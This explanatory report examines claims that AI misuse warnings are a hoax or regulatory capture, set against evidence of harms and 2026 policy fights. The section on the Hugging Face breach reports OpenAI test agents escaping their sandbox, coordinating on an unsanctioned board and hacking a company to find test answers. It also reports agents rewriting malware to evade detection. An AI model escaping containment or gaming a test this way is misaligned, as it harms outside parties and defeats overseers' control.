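# Claims that AI misuse warnings are exaggerated or self-serving, and the evidence on harms

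## What the dispute is about

Since at least 2023, AI companies, researchers and governments have warned that people can use artificial intelligence (AI) to break into computer networks, defraud strangers, make sexual images of people without their consent, manipulate voters or develop biological weapons. Politicians, investors, rival companies and some researchers call the warnings a hoax, an exaggeration, an advertisement or a way to shut out competitors. On September 10, 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had blocked attempts to use them for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026). Four days later, President Donald Trump called "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" a "HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls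 AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

Anthropic described people who use AI to cause harm, while Trump's post starts from AI that has escaped human control. People also confuse these two risks in much of the wider argument.

### Misuse, loss of control and accidents

Misuse means harm that a person causes by using an AI system for a harmful purpose, as when a fraudster has a chatbot write lies. Loss of control means harm from an AI system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, without anyone misusing it. In an ordinary accident, the system makes a mistake, and neither it nor any person was working towards the harm.

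*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws similar distinctions according to which party, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, the user has bad intent and acts against the developer's wishes. In what the paper calls misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. In a mistake, no party has bad intent. For example, an AI agent (a system that carries out many steps on its own) running a power grid might burn out a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The paper separates these from structural harms, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and which no change to a single one of them would have prevented. The categories can overlap. A misaligned system could recruit a criminal to help it steal its own files, which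 would be both misalignment and misuse.

The distinction between misuse and loss of control matters in practice because the remedies differ and may conflict. Developers try to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, and to prevent loss of control by building systems that do what people want. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current methods for building such systems plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, since an AI that reliably serves human goals can also serve the goals of someone who wants to do damage. They think methods without this side effect are possible in principle.

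### The Hugging Face breach

One recent event is hard to fit into these categories. On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model had powered the agents and that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. On those facts, almost anyone would have suspected that a criminal had misused a capable model.

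Five days later, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own and that nobody had sent them. The company had been testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit security flaws. The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking work to measure the models' full ability.

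OpenAI's later technical report describes how the test led to an attack on Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and some may have been impossible. Agents that could not find an answer began to look for one outside the task. They left notes for one another in a shared software store, exploited a previously unknown flaw in that store to reach the internet, and inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They then broke in by using login credentials that other people had left exposed online and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process the platform's datasets, and they downloaded four private code repositories.

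This was a real cyberattack on Hugging Face, but it was not misuse, because no person wanted the harm. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as believing that "there was no malicious intent" at OpenAI. The attack was also not much like the burnt-out power line. The subtitle of *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* calls it an "accidental cyberattack", which is right about OpenAI's wishes but misleading about the agents' conduct. Staff of METR, which evaluates AI models, and of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes agents that used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate a multi-day hack.

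That leaves loss of control, and the breach fits only the broader definition given above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 30 countries and international organisations helped to guide, uses the term only for systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". OpenAI regained control by stopping the tests after it traced the activity, and by July 25 it had shut down the research model.

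Public records have not settled the matter. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor with software-written summaries. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) gives the cause as "malfunction or misuse", while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as a malfunction during testing. A count of misuse based on such entries could include or exclude the same breach. The law has a similar difficulty. A legal commentary on Mondaq points out that the main US computer crime statute requires intent, and no human at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face.

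A breach can be misuse even if an AI does the work by itself, as a case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows. A group that the company links to Russian state espionage built agents that noticed when security software had detected their malware, rewrote the malware until it went undetected, and prepared it for use again. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the workflows. This was still misuse because people had chosen the targets, many of them in the Ukrainian government and armed forces.

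The breach is evidence of capability. Models that can break into a hardened company to cheat on a test could presumably do so for a thief, and OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents in this way. That is a fairly strong forecast about misuse, but not an instance of it.

### Safeguards, open-weight models, threat reports and uplift

The filters that OpenAI had switched off are one kind of safeguard. Safeguards are measures a developer takes to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, and banning accounts. They can also block legitimate users. When Hugging Face entered the attackers' commands into commercial models to analyse them, the safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

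The company turned instead to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model and run it on their own computers, where its developer cannot see what they do with it. Criminals have the same freedom that helped the investigators. Bengio and colleagues note that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after release and that users can more easily remove its safeguards.

A company may publish a threat report, which describes malicious activity it found on its own service or at its customers. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers December 2025 to August 2026 and seven kinds of activity: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and wrote that they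 "aren't typical misuse". Cases chosen this way can show that a kind of misuse exists and how it works, but not how common it is.

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. Researchers measure it in uplift studies, which, as Bengio and colleagues define them, compare people who have the AI with people who have some baseline, such as the internet alone. Anthropic uses the word a little differently, for how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than without, and looks at speed, scale and depth. The two quantities can come apart. A beginner might do far better on a laboratory task with AI and never hurt anybody, while a practised gang might learn nothing new from a model and still rob ten times as many victims because it works faster. (A neighbouring term, marginal risk, means the harm an AI system adds to what the same people could do with tools they already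 have.)

### From 2023 to late 2026

The dispute in its present form is about three years old. Most of the earlier dates below come from Bengio and colleagues, and the dates concerning the White House come from ABC News.

- November 2023: a summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain, issued a declaration on the risks of the most capable AI, among them misuse, problems of control and cyberattacks.
- January 2025: the first *International AI Safety Report* came out, and Trump, back in office, revoked the Biden administration's order on AI oversight.
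- March 2025: Anthropic published a threat report, and followed it with others in August and November.
- During 2025: several developers gave new models extra safeguards, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.
- February 2026: the second *International AI Safety Report* came out.
- June 2026: Trump issued a fuller AI order of his own.
- July 2026: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and two members of Congress cited the breach in a bill they named the AI Kill Switch Act, as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* records.
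- September 10, 2026: Anthropic published its fourth threat report.
- September 12, 2026: Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI.
- September 14, 2026: Trump posted that fears about AI were a hoax.
- November 2026: a broad review of AI risks, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), placed misuse and crime among the risks "already more pronounced" in actual incidents.

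### Which harm does "hoax" deny?

Trump's posts in September followed an essay by Amodei and seem to respond to it. The essay had based its case on AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and on the swarm of agents that attacked Hugging Face. Both are concerns about control of AI. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) reports that Trump named Amodei in his posts. One post, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump crowns himself 'hoax buster' in cryptic post spree downplaying AI apocalypse* (2026), specifically denied only that "AI is going to take over the World", but the phrase "all other things bad" extended the denial to all other harms, including bank fraud and biological weapons, with no separate argument for any of them.

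The same conflation happens in the other direction. Fortune (2026) presented the Hugging Face breach as a possible warning sign, after years in which people had dismissed such predictions as hypothetical or alarmist. If the breach vindicates anyone, it vindicates people who warned about control. It provides little evidence about whether chatbots have made fraud worse.

No one can test the claim that "the warnings" are exaggerated until it is tied to a specific harm. Someone could reasonably doubt that AI will take over the world and still accept every documented case of fraud. The strength of the evidence also varies widely between harms. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed work published before December 2025, found robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, but for risks that depend on future abilities they had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

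### Four claims

Critics make four separate claims about even a single harm, often together: that it does not occur, that it occurs but AI adds little to it, that the people who warn of it are insincere, and that the rules those people propose would favour them. Any one of these claims can be true while the other three are false.

If nobody has ever built a biological weapon with AI's help, then that harm has not occurred so far, and it is also false that it occurs with little help from AI. A company that warns about it may still be sincere, and may be asking for rules that would cost it more than they cost its rivals.

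If scammers use a chatbot to write letters that they would otherwise have written about as well themselves, the victims' losses are real, but AI contributes little to them. A company could honestly overestimate that contribution, and here too it could be asking for rules that hurt its own business.

A warning can be accurate even if the person giving it is insincere. An executive might privately think a warning is nonsense and repeat it to make a product sound powerful, while criminals somewhere are doing exactly what it describes and could not have done it without AI. The rules under discussion might also be ones the executive would hate.

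A licence that a rich company can afford and a start-up cannot will favour the rich company, even if the danger is grave, AI is its main cause, and the company's leaders are sincerely worried about it.

Some of these claims contradict each other. "It does not happen" and "it happens but AI adds little" cannot both be true of the same harm at the same time, so a critic who argues both must have different harms in mind. Trump's posts also contain an awkward combination for his own side. ABC News reports that he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Rules that would ruin the companies that want them do not favour those companies, though the leaders might be expecting milder rules than Trump had in mind.

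Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Records of incidents help show whether a harm occurs, and comparisons of people with and without AI help show how much AI adds. The evidence for sincerity is what people say in private and what they do when a warning costs them money. Working out whom a rule would favour requires reading the rule and identifying who would pay for it. ABC News mentioned in its coverage of Anthropic's threat report that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The planned sale is a fair reason to ask about motive, but it is not evidence of whether someone sent Claude the requests that Anthropic says it blocked.

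## The view that the warnings are a hoax

Trump began posting on Monday, September 14, 2026, the day technology shares fell. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, saying that his employer and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Four days later Amodei published his essay, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it.

### What Trump and his allies said

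Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", ABC News reported. According to Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, Trump put the warnings on the same list as climate change, the Russia investigation and his own impeachments, and accused Democrats of stoking the panic. Vice President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him, Stan reports.

The same day, Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at the All-In Summit, a technology podcast's conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump told the audience, "The whole thing is a hoax." He said the push for a slowdown benefited people who did not want AI to succeed, who might be "political people" or China, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

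David Sacks had been making a more developed case for almost a year. Sacks, a venture capitalist and a host of the All-In podcast, was Trump's chief AI adviser until March 2026 and still helps to lead the president's science council. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that in November 2025 he blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" ("doomer" is a mocking name for someone who expects AI to end in catastrophe). Basu writes that after Coxon resigned, Sacks and his co-hosts suggested that the outcry was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, and connected it to the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports that Sacks also suggested the resignation itself was "orchestrated". In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI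 developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he used a milder word, "panic".

Huang does not go as far as either man. *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he rejected predictions that AI could end the world as "not grounded in science", but also praised Coxon's courage and said that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel it is out of control. He thinks the panic has created a false choice between speed and safety. A few days earlier, at a Goldman Sachs conference, he suggested that alarm about AI and cybersecurity is good for the security business: "What better way to create demand than to create a problem". Huang also has a financial stake, since a slowdown would hurt Nvidia's chip sales, and the company's shares fell 3.4 per cent that Monday.

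Three Republican senators suspected that AI companies were acting out of financial self-interest. In Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026), Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, described "rent-seeking by giant companies" that want the government to shut out competitors. Rick Scott of Florida said companies constantly asked him for regulation when he was governor, and he took this to mean that they wanted no competition. Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were "generating their own demand for future security products".

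### The argument behind the word

None of these speakers set out the full argument, but their remarks combine into one. AI developers have issued warnings before, and nothing much happened. A small circle of donors funds many of the institutes now repeating the warnings, and former Biden officials have joined in. The warnings peaked eight weeks before the midterm elections. Acting on them would hold back American companies while Chinese companies carried on. On this view, any one of these facts could be a coincidence, but together they are what one would expect if somebody had manufactured the alarm.

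This is a respectable way to reason, and juries use it. How strongly it supports the hoax view depends on whether we would expect the same facts if the warnings were honest, which has to be judged separately for each fact.

### The GPT-2 precedent

The best-known earlier warning dates from February 2019, when OpenAI declined to release the full version of GPT-2, a model that predicts the next word of a text and could write several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI cited "concerns about malicious applications" in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). The uses it feared included misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords). Programmers discussed the list in a forum thread called *A new, more powerful model by OpenAI*.

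OpenAI then released larger versions in stages and put out the largest in November 2019. It wrote at the time that it had "seen no strong evidence of misuse so far". According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers had considered the affair a publicity stunt from the start, though people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed it. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but doubted that it warranted "all the fanfare".

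The precedent is damaging because some of the same people are still issuing warnings. Amodei and Jack Clark, both now at Anthropic, co-wrote the 2019 announcement, as the AI critic Gary Marcus points out. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus calls the seven years since a long routine of "scare, hype, release". Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits that description, at least outwardly. It announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public because of its hacking abilities, and two months later released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards, as Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* recounts.

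GPT-2 is weaker evidence for this view than it looks. OpenAI reported no misuse on the day it released the largest model, so the finding covered only the previous nine months, when people had the smaller versions and any copies other researchers had made. The company also conceded that it could not know of every threat. It had never claimed that disaster was certain, and the tests it commissioned gave its worry some support. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed they could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. In a Cornell survey, readers gave text from the largest model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. OpenAI took the small gap as a reason to go ahead with the release, but warned in the same post that people would be more likely to misuse text generators as the output became more reliable and coherent.

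Output did become more reliable, and threat reports now cover most of the misuses on the 2019 list. How much AI adds to those crimes is a separate question, but the list was mostly right about what people would try, though it was early.

The failed alarm over GPT-2 is also weak evidence about much stronger models. GPT-2 wrote plausible paragraphs, while the warning about Mythos Preview was based on thousands of vulnerabilities in operating systems and browsers, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. The makers of that software can check whether a flaw is real, whereas nobody in 2019 could check a fear about fake news that had not yet been written. Someone who remembers GPT-2 therefore has good reason to discount Amodei's unsupported word, but hardly any to discount a flaw that a browser maker has confirmed. Ingram, who shares some of the suspicion, adds in *Anthropic's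 new Mythos model* that people who bring up the boy who cried wolf tend to forget that the wolf does come at the end of the fable.

### Who pays for the warnings

Sacks relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt for his account of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". She studies technology culture and has mapped hundreds of groups that promote strict AI regulation or a halt to development. She traces more than $1 billion in funding to a few donors, including Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The donors belong to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to try to work out how to do the most good. Weiss-Blatt concludes that the push for regulation is "top down" rather than grassroots. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 per cent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 per cent of Americans, thought that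 AI's benefits outweigh its harms. He took the gap as a sign that "propaganda money" had changed Americans' minds.

A fuller version of the argument appears in Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026), the work of a group that campaigns against online censorship. It describes a loop. AI companies commission evaluations, safety organisations produce and interpret alarming incidents, philanthropists subsidise the journalists who cover them, and the resulting fear strengthens demands to give the evaluators more power. Investors in the AI companies also support the institutions that assess them. The article names people who, it says, moved into AI from the policing of social media. One is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested to Facebook's Oversight Board ways of restricting Trump's account short of a ban, and who in 2023 joined a committee advising an OpenAI grant programme.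 Another target is METR, whose staff helped to investigate the Hugging Face breach. The foundation objects to its chief executive's politics and to its work with the RAND Corporation, a research institute that gets more than half its money from the federal government. (That government is now Trump's, which makes RAND an odd member of a conspiracy against him.)

An evaluator that depends on the goodwill of the company it evaluates has a conflict of interest, and ten institutes with the same funder should not count as ten independent sources. But shared funding is at most evidence of coordination, and does not prove that the institutes' claims are false. Even if the foundation is right about who would gain power, the reported incidents could all be real. The loop played no part in disclosing the breach at Hugging Face, for example. Hugging Face announced the attack before it knew whose agents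 were responsible, and OpenAI then admitted its involvement, which was deeply embarrassing for the company.

The poll is also weak evidence for Sacks's view. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the human extinction that the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the money has done very little to spread the fear it was meant to spread. Adelstein also pointed out that if some wealthy people agree that a risk is serious, that "isn't an argument against it". Open Philanthropy, Moskovitz's organisation and by Weiss-Blatt's account the largest donor by far, said that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also sees enormous potential in the technology.

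The same method can be applied to critics of AI safety advocates. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 tweets attacking these advocates and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each line of attack spiked just after Coxon resigned. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the All-In podcast, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or industry-backed political groups. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) reports that Sacks has endorsed a midterm campaign operation worth more than $100 million that aims to punish candidates who favour tougher regulation.

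Johnston sympathises with the people under attack. He searched for hostile tweets but did not run the same search on the other side, so his data cannot show which camp is better organised. Spontaneous anger would also cause a spike after a huge news story, and some of the heaviest posters had no known link to the industry. Still, anyone who thinks money and coordination discredit the warnings has to explain why they do not also discredit the backlash.

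### The election and China

The midterms were on November 3, and a scare about AI in September could plausibly have hurt a president who had tied himself to the technology. Coxon may well have timed his resignation deliberately, but he could still have been sincere, and nobody has produced public evidence that someone else chose the timing.

The election theory fits the longer record poorly. Anthropic published three threat reports in 2025, a year without national elections. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because a test went wrong, not because of the election. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies endorsed pacing development that month, Johnston notes. Altman, who supported Amodei's essay, had met Trump days earlier on the sidelines of the Republican midterm convention, a person familiar with the meeting told the Associated Press. The other half of the "psyop" theory,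 the threat from open-source AI, concerns commercial advantage and does not depend on the election.

The administration's most important premise is the threat from China. Sacks built Trump's original AI policy on treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the overriding threat. In January 2026, Fortune described him as equating calls for more safety infrastructure with wilfully abandoning the race. He may be right that an American slowdown would help Chinese developers, particularly if no agreement required them to slow down too. Altman conceded part of the point when he asked the government to help with international coordination.

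But this is an argument about what to do, and it doesn't show that the warnings are false. A warning can be true even if acting on it has drawbacks. The argument also applies much more to proposals to slow development than to most work against misuse. Banning a fraudster's account, for example, doesn't help Chinese laboratories. Budd seemed to see this difference. He opposed slowing down because China would not do the same, but he wanted the companies to concentrate their engineers on safety.

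### Takeover or misuse?

In their reported remarks, Trump, Sacks, Huang and the three senators did not dispute any of the cases in Anthropic's September threat report. Trump talked about robots and AI "taking over", and otherwise mentioned only "all other things bad".

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), they could simply agree not to create it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. He argued that product liability, the law that makes companies pay for the damage their products do, already disciplines AI developers. That argument is hard to reconcile with the view that the warnings are a hoax, because liability applies only when a product has harmed somebody.

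Huang and Budd came closest to discussing misuse when they remarked on demand for security products. But neither said the attacks are imaginary, and companies that sell these products profit from real attacks as well as from rumours of them.

### What the same government did

The administration's conduct in 2026 suggests that it saw something to fear. In May, Mythos alarmed the White House enough that it considered government oversight of the most advanced models before release. Basu reports that Trump weakened the planned 90-day review after Sacks and industry leaders objected that three months was too long in such a fast-moving field.

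His order in June called instead for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what may leave the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), which sets out these events, treats the result as de facto licensing. Outsiders cannot easily tell how the federal testing works, because the administration was still refusing to release information about it in early November, according to The Information (2026).

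Trump boasted of some of this in the September posts, where he claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. That claim contradicts the view that everything bad about AI is a hoax, because if it were, there would have been nothing to stop.

His defenders can reasonably reply that a government can treat a model that finds flaws in browsers as a security problem, much as it treats a missile part, and still think that talk of human extinction is nonsense. The June measures don't require a belief in AI takeover. The withdrawal may not show much fear of the models, since the administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic and the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. The 90-day plan is better evidence of real concern because it was not aimed at one disliked company. This defense makes the policy consistent,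 but his defenders must give up "all other things bad" and accept that what people might do with these models is dangerous enough to justify pulling them from the market.

It covers the autumn less well. In November Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while according to China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). This language doesn't commit either country to much, but human control of AI is part of the wider alarm rather than a narrow security problem. Trump's talk of joint guardrails also contrasts with what he had written two months earlier, that the only guardrail AI needed was a president like himself.

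## The view that the warnings serve the companies that issue them

Senator Cruz's complaint of rent-seeking does not depend on the hoax theory, because a company can profit from a true warning. Critics describe three ways AI companies might profit from theirs. The warnings could lead to rules that shut out competitors, advertise the product by making it seem powerful, or draw attention away from harms the companies would rather not discuss.

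### How a safety rule can shut out competitors

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the rules that govern them, and that officials design and run those rules mainly for the industry's benefit. A rule that moves $100 million from ten million customers to five firms costs each customer $10 and earns each firm $20 million, so the firms hire lobbyists while the customers don't notice the loss. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry, or its largest firms, shapes rules to serve itself instead of the public.

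Stigler thought that industries wanted help against substitutes as well as new entrants, as when butter producers sought to suppress margarine. He also found that in the 1930s, American states tended to set stricter weight limits for trucks where railways carried freight over short distances, on which trucks threatened them most. Open-weight models are a similar substitute for proprietary AI models.

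Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described the coalition behind many such rules in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists campaign on moral grounds for laws that close liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers favor the same laws because they remove competition on Sundays, and politicians can please both groups while citing only the moral argument. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the idea to AI in a 2023 essay, with safety campaigners as the Baptists and AI executives as the bootleggers, and predicted that the executives would get what they wanted. He may be right, but whether executives profit from regulation has no bearing on whether the campaigners are right about the risks.

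*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) explains how a firm can gain from a measure that raises its own costs, as long as the measure hurts its rivals more. The rivals then produce less or charge more, which raises the market price, and the firm profits if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. It does not have to sell at a loss first, as it would in a price war, or drive any rival into bankruptcy. AI companies sometimes point out that the rules they support would cost them money. On this theory, that is little evidence against self-interest without an estimate of what the same rules would cost their competitors.

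### A $20 million duty

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to test its models, monitor their use and file reports, and that this costs $20 million a year whatever the developer's size. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in $20 billion a year, and half of revenue for one that takes in $40 million. The large firm could cover the cost with a price rise too small to notice, while the small firm would have to raise its prices by 50 per cent without losing any customers. If the small firm closed and its customers spent their $40 million at the large firm instead, the large firm would recover its $20 million as long as half of the new revenue was profit. If ten such firms closed and their customers also switched, a profit margin of 5 per cent would be enough.

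If the law exempted every firm with revenue under $500 million, the threshold California set for the heaviest duties in its 2025 AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the small firm would pay nothing and the large firm would still pay $20 million. The law would then slightly favour the small firm. The burden relative to revenue would be heaviest for firms just above the threshold: one with revenue of $600 million would pay 3.3 per cent of it, 33 times the large firm's share. An exemption can therefore protect start-ups and still help the market leaders against the companies just behind them.

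An exemption based on size does not solve the problem that some duties create for open-weight developers. A company that runs a model on its own servers can see what customers ask of it and probably has filters already, so a duty to monitor users is just one more expense. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what users ask of it and cannot revoke a download. Even an open-weight developer as rich as Alibaba therefore cannot comply with a duty to monitor users, ban abusive customers or withdraw a dangerous model. It can comply with a duty to test before release, because it can run the tests as well as a closed developer can.

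Nobody can stop a criminal from using a downloaded model. This makes monitoring rules especially hard on open-weight models, but it is also the main reason to worry about them, and a law that treated open and closed models identically would ignore a real difference in risk. Mishcon de Reya accept the security argument in principle and think it becomes much stronger once models consistently beat human experts at hacking. They also think restrictions would do little against a state or anyone else able to train a model or steal one. Restrictions would therefore help mainly against less capable attackers while doing some harm to competition, and people can reasonably disagree about whether that trade-off is worthwhile.

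### The accusation, from 2023 to 2026

Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI. That month Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He feared that a handful of companies would come to control AI. Meta was giving away its Llama models at the time, so it had as clear an interest in the outcome as the companies he accused.

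Both men were objecting to talk of extinction, but the best-known version of the charge, made on October 14, 2025, concerned state laws. David Sacks, then at the White House, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

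Sacks was replying to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that described AI systems as grown more than made, and as something their makers do not fully understand. Clark called the attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, would prefer a single federal standard, and had supported SB 53 only because Congress had not acted. He compared the law's transparency requirements to food and medicine labels, and argued that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could help everyone.

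SB 53 is a poor example of what Sacks described. Its heaviest duties begin at $500 million in revenue, which few start-ups reach. Most major AI companies also do not seem to have seen the law as an advantage. Anthropic was the only one to back the bill publicly, and OpenAI said only after it passed that it could "live with it". Sacks has a better argument about the "frenzy" as a whole, because a company that has to follow different AI laws in dozens of states pays lawyers for each of them, and small firms are least able to bear such fixed costs. But Clark was also asking for a federal standard, so the two largely agreed on this point. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the capture theory "a convenient line" for some of Anthropic's competitors.

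LeCun returned to the subject a month later, after Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude for a largely automated espionage campaign. Senator Chris Murphy responded to the report by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He thought they were using dubious studies to try to get open-source models "regulated out of existence."

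The motive LeCun proposed, turning senators against open-weight models, does not fit this report very well. The spies used Claude, a closed model, on a service that Anthropic itself monitored. A company with that motive could have chosen a better example than a failure of its own safeguards. The report could still help the case against open-weight models indirectly, since Anthropic caught the group and the developer of a downloaded model could not have done so.

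By July 2026 the argument centered on open-weight models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that the two fierce competitors were both warning Washington about powerful open-weight models, and that closed developers stood to gain from extra scrutiny of those models. eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported that more than 50 technology companies supported an open letter urging policymakers not to restrict open-weight models. Nvidia was among them, and Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic came under pressure when it declined to sign.

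Dario Amodei answered that his company had never advocated a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He asked instead for tighter controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment going to authoritarian governments, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he rejected the letter's claim that openness necessarily favours defenders. He worries, for example, that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic wanted tests before release to settle such questions.

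All three policies would also benefit Anthropic commercially, though to different degrees. Chip controls hold back Chinese competitors, and a crackdown on distillation protects Anthropic's product. Testing costs Anthropic money, but Mishcon de Reya note that a rich laboratory can absorb the cost more easily than a small open-source team. They call Anthropic's proposed exemption for smaller developers "the right structure", but do not think AI companies should set the threshold.

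### A "DMV for AI"

In June 2026 Amodei proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside auditors would examine any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the government could block those that failed, according to BeInCrypto's *Dario Amodei Demands Power to Block Unsafe AI*. Sacks called this "a DMV for AI", after the US state offices that issue driving licences.

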